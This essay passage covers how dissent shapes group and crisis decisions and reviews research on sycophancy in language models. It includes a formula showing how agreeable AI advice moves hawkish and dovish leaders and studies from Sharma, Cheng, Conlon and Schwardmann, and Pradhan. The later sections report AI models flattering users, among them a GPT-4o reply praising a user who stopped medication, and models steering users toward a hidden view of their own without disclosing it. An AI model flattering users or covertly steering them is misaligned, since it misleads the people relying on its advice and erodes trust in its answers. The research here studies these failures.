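*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring whether dissent leads to the right answer. Students in groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Taken together, the 40 facts about the candidates favoured candidate C, who had seven strengths and three faults, while each rival had four strengths and six faults. But each student saw all three of C's faults and only three of C's strengths. Most of those strengths differed from student to student, so a group could identify the best pilot only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. A crisis meeting has the same structure when the admiral and the foreign minister each know something that would change the other's mind.

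Before the groups met, the researchers asked each student for a preference and used the answers to compose the groups.

| Composition of the group | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members had the full file | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but none preferred the right candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the right candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

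In the third row, a dissenter who was wrong still helped. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that began in agreement, and brought up 71% of the available facts rather than 54%. One unanimous group mentioned no facts at all, and its members stopped once they found that their preferences matched. It made little difference whether one member dissented or all three preferred different candidates.

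The 62% figure warrants caution because the researchers could not assign preferences at random, and students who saw through the misleading file may have been unusually perceptive. The groups also knew that a correct answer existed and had no fixed time limit. Even so, when members honestly disagreed but none favored the right pilot, most groups chose the wrong one.

Two related experiments examined both real and assigned dissent. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey measured how far groups drawn from 201 employees and managers sought information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly by lowering the group's confidence. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2008), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied the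 tendency to put more money into a losing course, much as a government might send more troops because the first ones failed. That tendency fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate. The procedure may therefore be most useful where doubts already exist, because it makes the group consider them.

### Giving every option an advocate

If sincere disagreement helps, a leader could make sure that advisers who already disagree all get a proper hearing. The political scientist George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed a system for doing this. Departments argue over policy anyway, and George wanted to turn those arguments into a balanced debate in front of the president. The president's office would make sure that each serious option had an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and watch for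 breakdowns in the process, such as advisers settling their differences privately and presenting the president with a single recommendation.

The system needs advocates with roughly equal information, staff and standing with the president. If the defence secretary has a thousand planners and satellite photographs, and the official who favours talks has two assistants and a memo, that official has little chance of winning the debate. Jost and colleagues found that presidential decisions followed the views of the advisers who attended and spoke, so an imbalance among those advisers probably affects the decision.

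George's system also needs a custodian, normally the national security adviser, who runs the process without pushing a policy. The custodian strengthens weak advocates, finds someone to argue for an unpopular option and arranges independent checks on evidence. Staying neutral is hard because a person who sees the president every day forms opinions and has chances to promote them. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, traces how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, changed from a broker between departments into an advocate through four episodes: arms control talks with Moscow, the Ogaden War between Ethiopia and Somalia, the opening of relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. A custodian who does stay neutral may lack the influence to make powerful ministers follow the rules.

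Lastly, the debate takes time. Kennedy had six days between seeing the photographs of Soviet missiles and announcing the blockade, and for much of that time the public did not know there was a crisis. A president facing incoming missiles would have only minutes. Multiple advocacy is therefore better suited to choosing a strategy, or plans for a future crisis, than to making decisions under attack.

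### Israel's devil's advocate office

Some governments employ staff permanently to argue against prevailing assessments. After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, a state inquiry found that intelligence analysts had clung to a theory about when Egypt would be ready to fight. Israeli military intelligence then created a small office to challenge its own analysts' assessments. The office is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, which means roughly "the opposite is more likely" in Aramaic.

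On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251, according to CTC Sentinel (2024). The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a report by Israel's Channel 12 that the head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate office warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were letters challenging the prevailing assessment, sent to all senior decision-makers in the army and the political leadership.

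The decision-makers may not have read the letters, let alone discussed them. The warning was also broad, since a "confrontation" with Hamas could mean another round of rocket fire. Readers may also have discounted it, because an office that exists to disagree will send worrying letters in quiet years too. Judging the quality of the office's warnings would require knowing how many others it had sent and how often they came true.

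Sincere dissent also failed in those weeks. A sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, emailed the intelligence director of the Gaza Division and other senior intelligence officers. The Hamas plan was no longer only on paper, the sergeant wrote in the email, which is quoted by the American defence research institute IDA, and it was time to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare cites an Israeli broadcaster's report that Unit 8200 did not send a document on Hamas's preparations to the highest-ranking officials. The sergeant had conviction and specific evidence but too little rank. The head of the devil's advocate office also changed nothing, despite being able to write to anyone.

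A better critic might not have been enough to prevent the surprise of 7 October. CTC Sentinel concludes that several problems had built up among both politicians and intelligence officers, with no single glaring failure. The IDF's *Early Warning Revisited* finds that the army's senior command, as well as the intelligence services, had not noticed that their ideas about deterring Hamas no longer fitted the facts. These findings complicate a popular argument for more official dissenters. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Shattering the Echo Chamber* (2025), by the retired general Paul Nakasone and Brett Goldstein, lists 7 October among the disasters that red teams, groups assigned to attack a plan or imitate an adversary, could have made less likely, but it does not mention that Israel already had a similar office.

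### American red teams

CIA director George Tenet set up the Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to write short, speculative papers on possibilities that ordinary analysts might neglect. One from 2010, which WikiLeaks published, was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such papers can help readers imagine more possibilities, but they don't oppose a particular decision as a devil's advocate would, so nobody has to accept or reject them. Most of the papers are secret, so outsiders can judge the Red Cell's design better than its effect.

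Military red teams work closer to decisions. After the invasion of Iraq went badly, the US Army founded a school in 2004 to teach planners to question assumptions, and within a decade many of the regional and functional commands used such methods. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, argues that this practice has since declined. The school closed in 2021 with no designated successor. Many commands kept teams that play the enemy but dropped those that examined the command's own reasoning. Gerber argues that war games are no substitute, because a plan can beat a simulated enemy while wrongly assuming that an ally's army will fight.

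Gerber served on the red team of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In 2013 the command's planners assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after international troops left, and that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The planners had acknowledged the red team's scenarios, but nobody had ordered contingency plans for them, and no rule required the planners to show the alternatives to the commander. Commanders received the red team's findings only through optional briefings.

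This is one participant's account, and it features two cases in which the team was right. It omits how often the team challenged an assumption that proved correct, which a commander would need to know before giving the team more power. The account of what happened to the objections is more persuasive because it does not depend on the team's record; even a perfect critique would have got no further.

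Since 2015, a directive has required American intelligence reports to identify core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why the analysts set those alternatives aside. Gerber recommends that planners treat red-team findings the same way. Nakasone and Goldstein likewise want leaders either to change course or to give a clear reason for refusing.

### What a dissenter needs in order to change a decision

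Four conditions separate the Missile Crisis from most of the failures. Good objections have failed because these conditions were missing, but one success is too little evidence to treat them as a formula for good decisions. They apply to a person, an office or an AI system, and an observer can check each of them.

1. Access: the objection reaches the person who decides, in the dissenter's own words. Staff whose plan is under attack cannot shorten it or leave it out. Robert Kennedy sat in the room, while the Central Command red team depended on a briefing that commanders could skip. The check is whether the leader read or heard the objection, because delivery alone proves little.

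2. Standing: the leader has a reason to take this dissenter seriously. Rank can supply it, as can sincere belief, relevant expertise or a known record of being right. A dissenter who objects to everything needs the record most, and someone therefore has to keep count of the false alarms as well as the hits.

3. Timing: the objection arrives while the leader could still choose otherwise, and before the group has settled the larger question. A critic who joined Kennedy's advisers once they were comparing forceful steps would have come too late to question whether to take one. The check is to compare the time of the objection with the time at which the leader first stated a preference.

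4. A duty to answer: someone with authority must change the plan or record a specific reason for keeping it. Staff can turn this into a ritual too, by pasting the same two sentences under every objection. A useful answer names the evidence that would prove the objector right, so that if this evidence turns up a week later, the leader has to reopen the question.

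## Theory: when an agreeable adviser makes a hawk more hawkish

An AI adviser could easily meet some of these conditions, but one that repeats the leader's own opinion isn't dissenting. Even so, a fairly sycophantic adviser can leave a hawk more moderate than before. A simple formula, invented as an illustration and not based on data, shows when this happens.

### The arithmetic of agreeable advice

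Put the options in the blockade crisis on a scale of force from 0 to 10, with sanctions at about 2, escorting merchant ships at 5 and firing on the blockading ships at 8. Four quantities matter:

- L is the leader's prior, 8 for the hawk and 2 for the dove.
- m is the AI model's own lean, on the same scale.
- s is the pull of the user's view on the advice. At 0 the advice ignores that view, at 1 it repeats it exactly, and above 1 it goes further than the user did.
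- w is the weight the leader gives the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it).

The advice R and the leader's final choice F are then

R = m + s(L − m)

F = L + w(R − L).

Suppose the AI model leans toward escorts (m = 5) and moves halfway to the user's view (s = 0.5), and users give its advice a weight of 0.4. The hawk receives advice of 6.5 and moves from 8 to 7.4. The dove receives advice of 3.5 and moves from 2 to 2.6. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 4.8 even though the model shifted its advice toward each user's view, because the advice was still more moderate than what each already believed.

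Combining the two equations gives F − L = w(1 − s)(m − L), which shows why. When s is below 1, leaders move toward the AI model's lean. When s is 1, they don't move. When s is above 1, they move away from that lean, which is amplification. At s = 1.5, for example, the hawk ends at 8.6 and the dove at 1.4. So in this formula, an adviser makes a user's position more extreme only by going beyond it, not by merely agreeing.

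The weight w changes the size of the movement but never its direction. A value of 0.4 is realistic for ordinary people. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets in which people estimated a number, saw someone else's estimate and could revise their own. Participants moved 32% of the way toward advice that looked poor, 37% toward advice of unknown quality and 48% toward advice that looked good.

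Leaders may move less in response to advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) found in four studies that people with more power took less advice because they were more confident in their own judgment. But Jost and colleagues found that presidents' decisions varied a good deal with the advisers in the room. If w is only 0.2, the hawk in the first example ends at 7.7 instead of 7.4, so a stubborn leader gets half the benefit of a moderate adviser and half the harm of an extreme one.

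### A forceful lean moves everyone

If the AI model instead leans toward force, with m at 7 and s still at 0.5, the hawk ends at 7.8 and the dove at 3.0. The gap is again 4.8, but the average choice has risen from 5.0 to 5.4. The lean shifts the leaders as a group without affecting whether they move apart, which depends on the pull toward the user.

| Lean (m) | Pull (s) | Hawk's choice (from 8) | Dove's choice (from 2) | Gap | Average |
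|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

In the last row, the hawk has become more hawkish even though the two leaders have converged. Flattery limited this shift, since with s at 0 the same AI model would have moved the hawk to 8.4. Someone who studied only hawks would probably blame flattery for the shift, but making the model less sycophantic would increase it.

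The formula also treats force as a continuous scale, but real options come in steps. A hawk who drops from 8 to 7.4 on that scale is still closer to firing than to escorting, and may give the same order.

### Surer of the same choice

The formula's most misleading prediction is that advice has no effect when s equals 1. Agreement can make a leader more confident in an option without changing the leader's preference. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports experiments in which advice from a good adviser largely matched a person's first opinion. People's best guesses hardly changed, but their confidence rose significantly.

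*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports a similar pattern in six experiments. People often kept their estimate unchanged when the advice was close to it, and the closer the advice was, the more their confidence rose. So w is not really a constant. If s is 0.9, the hawk receives advice of 7.7 and the formula predicts a slight move to 7.88. These experiments suggest that many hawks would instead stay at 8 and become more confident in it.

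Confidence matters in a crisis because a leader may not give a drastic order until sure enough that it is right. Suppose a hawk is 60% sure that firing on the ships is right and will give the order at 70%. If an independent adviser who judges such questions correctly 70% of the time agrees, the hawk's confidence should rise to 78%. If the adviser is instead an AI model that automatically sides with the user half the time and is otherwise just as accurate, its agreement should raise the hawk's confidence only to 66%, which is too low to give the order. A hawk who mistakes the model for an independent adviser will be 78% confident and give the order, even though the hawk's preferred option hasn't changed.

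If the same AI model disagrees, the hawk's confidence should fall to 39%, just as it would if an independent adviser disagreed, because sycophancy never causes a model to disagree.

Officials start out overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only about 60% of the time (Dartmouth, *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, 2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, so overconfidence can be at least partly corrected.

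Choosing which evidence to show can have the same effect as agreeing outright. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who tells a chatbot a hypothesis, receives examples chosen to fit it, and treats them as independent evidence. They prove that the average belief in each hypothesis stays the same across many such users, but each user is likely to become surer of the hypothesis they first stated. A population of hawks and doves would therefore keep the same proportions but be harder to persuade.

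Batista and Griffiths then tested this on 557 people, who saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. A chatbot showed them further examples over three rounds. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. With random even numbers, which often contradicted people's guesses, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The ordinary chatbot's effect on confidence was statistically equivalent to that of a chatbot instructed to confirm each guess. However, the stakes in a number puzzle are low, and a president's view of an adversary is harder to refute with three examples.

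### Leaders who expect flattery

The formula assumes that leaders take advice at face value, but experienced leaders may not. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluations of their work. A supervisor who understands this can discount their agreement.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, apply the same idea to AI in Appendix B.4, partly to explain why sycophantic advice brought opposite-leaning participants closer together in their experiment. Two users want to choose the action that best fits the facts, but start with different beliefs. An AI system has a noisy but unbiased signal of the best action. It sends each user that signal plus some flattery, β, which it adds in the direction the user leans. A rational user doesn't know β exactly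 but knows its average, subtracts that amount, and then combines the remainder with their prior. The change in the gap between the users is

w[2(β − expected β) − initial gap].

Here w is again the weight on the advice, which is larger when the user is unsure and smaller when the signal is noisy or the amount of flattery is hard to predict. If users expect the right amount of flattery, the first term disappears and the gap shrinks by w times its original size, however sycophantic the system is.

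For example, with a signal of 5, flattery of 2 and a weight of 0.4, the hawk receives advice of 7 and the dove receives advice of 3. Leaders who expect flattery of 2 both infer the signal of 5 and end at 6.8 and 3.2, as they would with a candid adviser. Naive leaders, who expect no flattery, take the advice literally and end at 7.6 and 2.4, so they still converge, but by less. Their choices move apart only when the unexpected flattery exceeds 3 points, half the initial gap. With unexpected flattery of 4, they end at 8.4 and 1.6.

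A hawk can also be too suspicious. Suppose a hawk is used to flattery of 2, and the government installs a candid system without saying so. The hawk receives advice of 5, subtracts the usual 2 to get 3, and moves to 6, which is further toward restraint than the evidence warrants.

Discounting works well here because the flattery is a fixed amount that a user can subtract. If the advice instead moves a share s of the way to the user's view, as in the first formula, discounting becomes more sensitive to errors in estimating s as s approaches 1. At s = 0.9 the hawk receives 7.7. A hawk who knows the true value of s can work back to a lean of 5, but one who guesses 0.8 arrives at 6.5. At s = 1 the advice only repeats the leader's own view, so the leader cannot recover a second opinion from it. Discounting flattery also does not correct a lean toward force, which the leader would have to know about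 separately.

An AI's sycophancy may also vary by subject. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that a company can benefit from a sycophantic AI even when agreement itself earns no reward. In their model, the company wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, and users check some of the answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by making at least some answers sycophantic. The degree of sycophancy depends on the AI's reliability in that field. A minister who has learned how far to discount an AI model's advice on budgets may therefore misjudge how far to discount its advice on missiles.

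### Consulting the adviser again and again

A leader in a long crisis may consult an AI model dozens of times, stating a slightly different view each time. In the first formula, each consultation multiplies the leader's distance from the AI model's lean by 1 − w(1 − s). With s at 1.1 and m at 5, the first consultation moves the hawk only from 8 to 8.12, a shift few experiments would detect. After thirteen consultations, the hawk is almost at 10. With s at 0.5, five consultations bring the hawk down to about 6. These figures assume that the leader treats every answer as fresh advice. A careful leader would notice that the system was repeating itself with the same information, and would give the later answers little weight.

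*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and in each round voices an opinion drawn from their current belief. The chatbot replies with a piece of weak evidence. Sometimes it picks or invents whatever best supports that opinion, and otherwise it reports a random fact. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

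An impartial chatbot almost never misled users in this way. Misleading them became significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies, and a chatbot that was always sycophantic misled half of them. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. For a leader, the equivalent would be a series of accurate briefings that mention only an enemy's weaknesses.

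Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to infer how much. These users became falsely certain much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, they could detect the sycophancy. A truthful chatbot that selected its facts misled them more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. This result is less reassuring than Conlon and Schwardmann's, mainly because these users have to learn how sycophantic the chatbot is from the same replies that are shaping their beliefs. The simulated users also have no other source of information. A leader has intelligence reports and advisers, which should interrupt the spiral unless the analysts and advisers are consulting the same chatbot.

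### What experiments have to measure

Researchers can't tell how sycophantic an adviser was from the leaders' final choices alone, so they also have to examine the advice. For example, the gap between the hawk and the dove shrinks by a fifth if s is 0.5 and w is 0.4, but also if the adviser is completely candid (s = 0) and the leaders give it half that weight (w = 0.2).

| Quantity | How to measure it | The risk of leaving it out |
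|---|---|---|
| The leader's prior | Ask for a preferred option before any advice | Nobody can tell amplification from convergence |
| The AI model's lean | Ask about the same crisis without stating a view | A general push toward force looks like flattery of hawks |
| The pull toward the user | Change only the view the user states | A candid adviser that people ignore looks like a flatterer |
| The weight on the advice | Compare the first choice, the advice and the final choice | A strong bias in the advice looks harmless because few people followed it |
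| Confidence | Ask how sure people are before and after, and what they would order now | Agreement appears to have no effect |
| Expected flattery | Ask people to predict the advice that someone with the opposite view would get | Results from wary users get applied to naive ones |
| Repetition | Let people consult the adviser many times | Small effects go unnoticed |

An experiment also needs a group that receives no advice, because people sometimes moderate their views just by thinking again. If hawks fall from 8 to 7 on their own but only to 7.4 after consulting an AI model, the advice has made them more hawkish than they would have been without it, even though they are less hawkish than when they started.

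## Model tests: how far language models follow the user's view

In the formula for agreeable advice, the pull of the user's view (s) determines whether leaders move toward the model's lean or away from it. Researchers have measured that pull in real models since 2022, but their results rarely give a value for s.

The most direct method is to ask a model the same question twice with opposite opinions attached. Early tests put the opinion inside a short biography of the user. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that begins "I am a 38 year old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT". If the answer changes with the biography, the model is following the user's view, although some of the change may be harmless tailoring to the user.

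In another method, the researcher replies "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and counts how often the model abandons it. This test is easy to run, but a model may also back down because its first answer was close to a guess. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that some conformity reflects this kind of uncertainty.

Neither method suits personal advice, which often has no correct answer, so some researchers compare the model's reply with what people told the same user. The result depends heavily on which people they choose. Batzner and colleagues add that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether human readers perceived the answers as sycophantic. In many tests, a second language model grades the answers.

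### Approval in training, and OpenAI's failed update

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022) described language models' tendency to follow the user's view and attributed it to training on human approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examined that approval using 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), reward models often favoured a well-written reply confirming the misconception over a more accurate one. Tuning can then amplify that preference.

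Sycophancy probably has causes other than training on raters' approval. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models grew with size and with instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses rather than on raters' choices. The models would even endorse a sum they could recognise as wrong if the user had endorsed it first. Further training on artificial examples reduced the sycophancy.

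The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how user approval can mislead developers and make models more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law reports that when a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, the model replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

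The decision to release the update would fit well among Janis's cases. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and the users who tried it liked it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company overruled them because users liked the update, then began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. Users' approval had counted twice, once in training and again in the decision to launch. A ministry that chose its AI adviser by asking officials which memos they liked best would make the same mistake.

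### How much recent models agree

The *Science* study of 11 models is the best-known comparison with human advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested systems including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers used three sets of material:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, on which the models affirmed the user's action 48% more than people did;
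- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had judged to be in the wrong, and where the models sided with the user in 51% of cases;
- 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature, which the models affirmed 47% of the time.

The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the paper charts each model's difference from a human rate of 39% for the general requests. That would mean the models affirmed the user's action about 87% of the time. This rate excludes replies that neither affirmed nor rejected the action. For the typical model, only 885 replies gave a verdict either way, so most requests drew no explicit verdict.

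People sided with the Reddit users 0% of the time because the researchers selected posts on which the crowd had condemned the user. The people in the human baselines were also answering strangers and had little to gain by pleasing them, whereas a president's aides have a great deal to gain by pleasing the president. A model might be far more agreeable than strangers online and still less agreeable than a nervous cabinet, but the study has no data comparing models with cabinets.

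Conlon and Schwardmann tested many more models, 102 from 17 companies, on economic decisions such as how much to save or how much money to share with a stranger. They sent each model the same 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions. The two messages for each decision differed only in which way the user was leaning. Another model then counted the arguments in each reply. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's side than against it.

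Models released since 2024, including systems as recent as GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, show no significant trend. The estimated change is a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, well within the range of chance. Setting three of the models to reason for longer before answering shifted the balance of arguments by only a few points, in no consistent direction. Competition between companies hasn't visibly made models more sycophantic by this measure, but better models haven't solved the problem either.

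The imbalance is also milder than the word "sycophancy" suggests. In full conversations with the ordinary chatbot from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, about 62% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, so a hawk using it would hear roughly five arguments in favour of firing for every three against. About three quarters of the 102 models were less one-sided than this chatbot in their first replies.

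Developers' own figures can be even lower. Anthropic, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The classifier checked for behavior such as refusing to push back or praising excessively, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments. The 9% and the 62% don't contradict each other, because a reply can avoid flattery and still mention mostly the facts that suit the user.

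### How the user's wording and rank change the answer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people can reduce sycophancy by changing how they word their prompts. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) began with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in certainty, in whether the view belonged to "I" or "the user", and in whether the claim was positive or negative. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 questions and statements, and two of those models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

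The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions. Their sycophancy scores were higher for statements, by about 24% of the scale. Sycophancy was lowest for plain assertions, higher for statements with "I believe", and highest for those with "I am convinced". Attributing the view to "the user" instead of "I" reduced sycophancy slightly.

Dubois and colleagues then had a model rewrite each statement as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another answered, seeing only the question.

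Part of this result follows from the measure, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The effect of certainty is more informative, since the claim stayed the same and only the user's confidence changed. It is also more worrying for crisis advice, because leaders who are already convinced probably need criticism most. The hawk in the blockade example did ask a question, but asking how to break the blockade before it got stronger assumes that it must be broken soon. To get the benefit of a neutral question, a staff officer would also have to remove that assumption, perhaps by asking whether to act now, wait or negotiate.

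The user's rank may affect sycophancy as much as wording does. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) varied the user's stated role in tests on medical questions. In multi-turn conversations, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, 2.19 times as high for medical students and 1.23 times as high for nurses. If a layperson got such an answer 5% of the time, a physician would get one about 12% of the time. Some deference to a doctor about medicine is reasonable. A head of government has a different kind of authority, which is little evidence that they are right about an enemy's navy, but a model that responds to status in general would defer to them in the same way.

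Business tests come a little closer to the case of a leader giving orders. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, flawed directives from managers. Some challenged the faulty assumptions, while others tended to comply.

### Models that resist or steer the user

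In an earlier business experiment, a model almost never supported a user who wanted to add money to a past investment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini would show escalation of commitment, as people do when they keep funding a losing course. In one part, the model advised a financial vice-president who had put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, the vice-president proposed a plan for investing another $20 million. The researchers ran each combination of conditions 500 times.

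| How the first investment turned out | What the vice-president proposed | Support recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Reinvest in the same division | 5.6% |
| Well | Switch to the other division | 85.8% |
| Badly | Reinvest in the same division | 0% |
| Badly | Switch to the other division | 12.6% |

The paper describes "support" both as backing for the vice-president's plan and as backing for more money for the original division. On either reading, a vice-president who wanted to reinvest almost never got agreement. The other two rows are harder to interpret. If the figures mean backing for the plan, o4-mini usually endorsed abandoning a successful division and opposed abandoning a failing one, which is poor advice. If they mean backing for the original division, it recommended staying with a successful division when the vice-president wanted to leave but opposed staying when the vice-president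 proposed it, which would be contrarian rather than candid.

The same model behaved very differently in other roles. When two copies deliberated as equals about a failing investment, they put more money into it 99.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% when one copy made the decision and the other only advised. The average allocations reported for this part are inconsistent, so the exact figures need checking. In another part, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades and whose job and savings depended on it. It gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. A model that rejects a user's plan to reinvest may therefore still favor reinvesting because of the role its instructions assign. An AI adviser told to act as a loyal veteran of the administration could defend the administration's past decisions without the president asking it to.

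Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, provide the most useful evidence on models' own views, because they measured separately how far a model favours its own side and how far it follows the user. They made six models pick a side on each of 220 contested questions. They then asked each model for help with the same question twice, once as a user who leaned one way and once as a user who leaned the other. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the tested model had picked. The average of a model's scores with the two users measures the influence of its own side, and half the difference between them measures the influence of the user's. For example, a model that scores +3 with a user who shares its view and −1 with a user who opposes it gets 1 for the influence of its own side and 2 for the influence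 of the user's.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 tended to push its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on only 4%. All six models could argue either side at almost full strength when asked, so these differences come from training rather than ability.

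Users would find this steering hard to notice. When the user discussed a question as a hypothetical and leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the two agreed. Across both cases, 85% of these critical replies never mentioned that the model had a view. The steering was more than four times stronger on moral dilemmas than on public policy. A decision to bomb a port is both a moral dilemma and a policy question, so results from ordinary policy questions may understate how strongly a model would steer a leader.

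The apparent conflict between these findings and the 102-model comparison, in which every system favoured the user, may reflect what each study measured. Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments, while Pradhan and colleagues scored the overall stance of a reply. A model can list four reasons for the user's plan and two against it, then recommend against it or refuse to choose. A leader who skips to the recommendation and an aide who reads the whole reply could therefore get different impressions.

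Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three models that allowed such access. Ministral followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier could identify the side the model had picked from its internal activity with 88% accuracy, against 53% for a baseline guess. When the researchers altered that activity to oppose the model's own side, the advice reversed in two of the three models. So a model can have a lean that seldom appears in its answers, and a change in training or instructions might bring it out. The study used one English wording for each type of request and did not include users with no stated view.

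### When changing the answer is right

A good adviser should change its answer when someone supplies better information, and a test that only counts changed answers can't distinguish this from flattery. Li and colleagues therefore count a change as sycophantic only if it makes the answer less honest or rigorous. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests whether the two kinds of change can be separated in practice.

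Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They kept the questions that a model could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The claim came from the user, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. All four models changed some answers to match the user, but far more to match an apparently credible source. When the user and a source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

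Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This made almost no difference. The models do not appear to tailor each answer to please its reader, though training on approval may still have created the habit of following the user's view.

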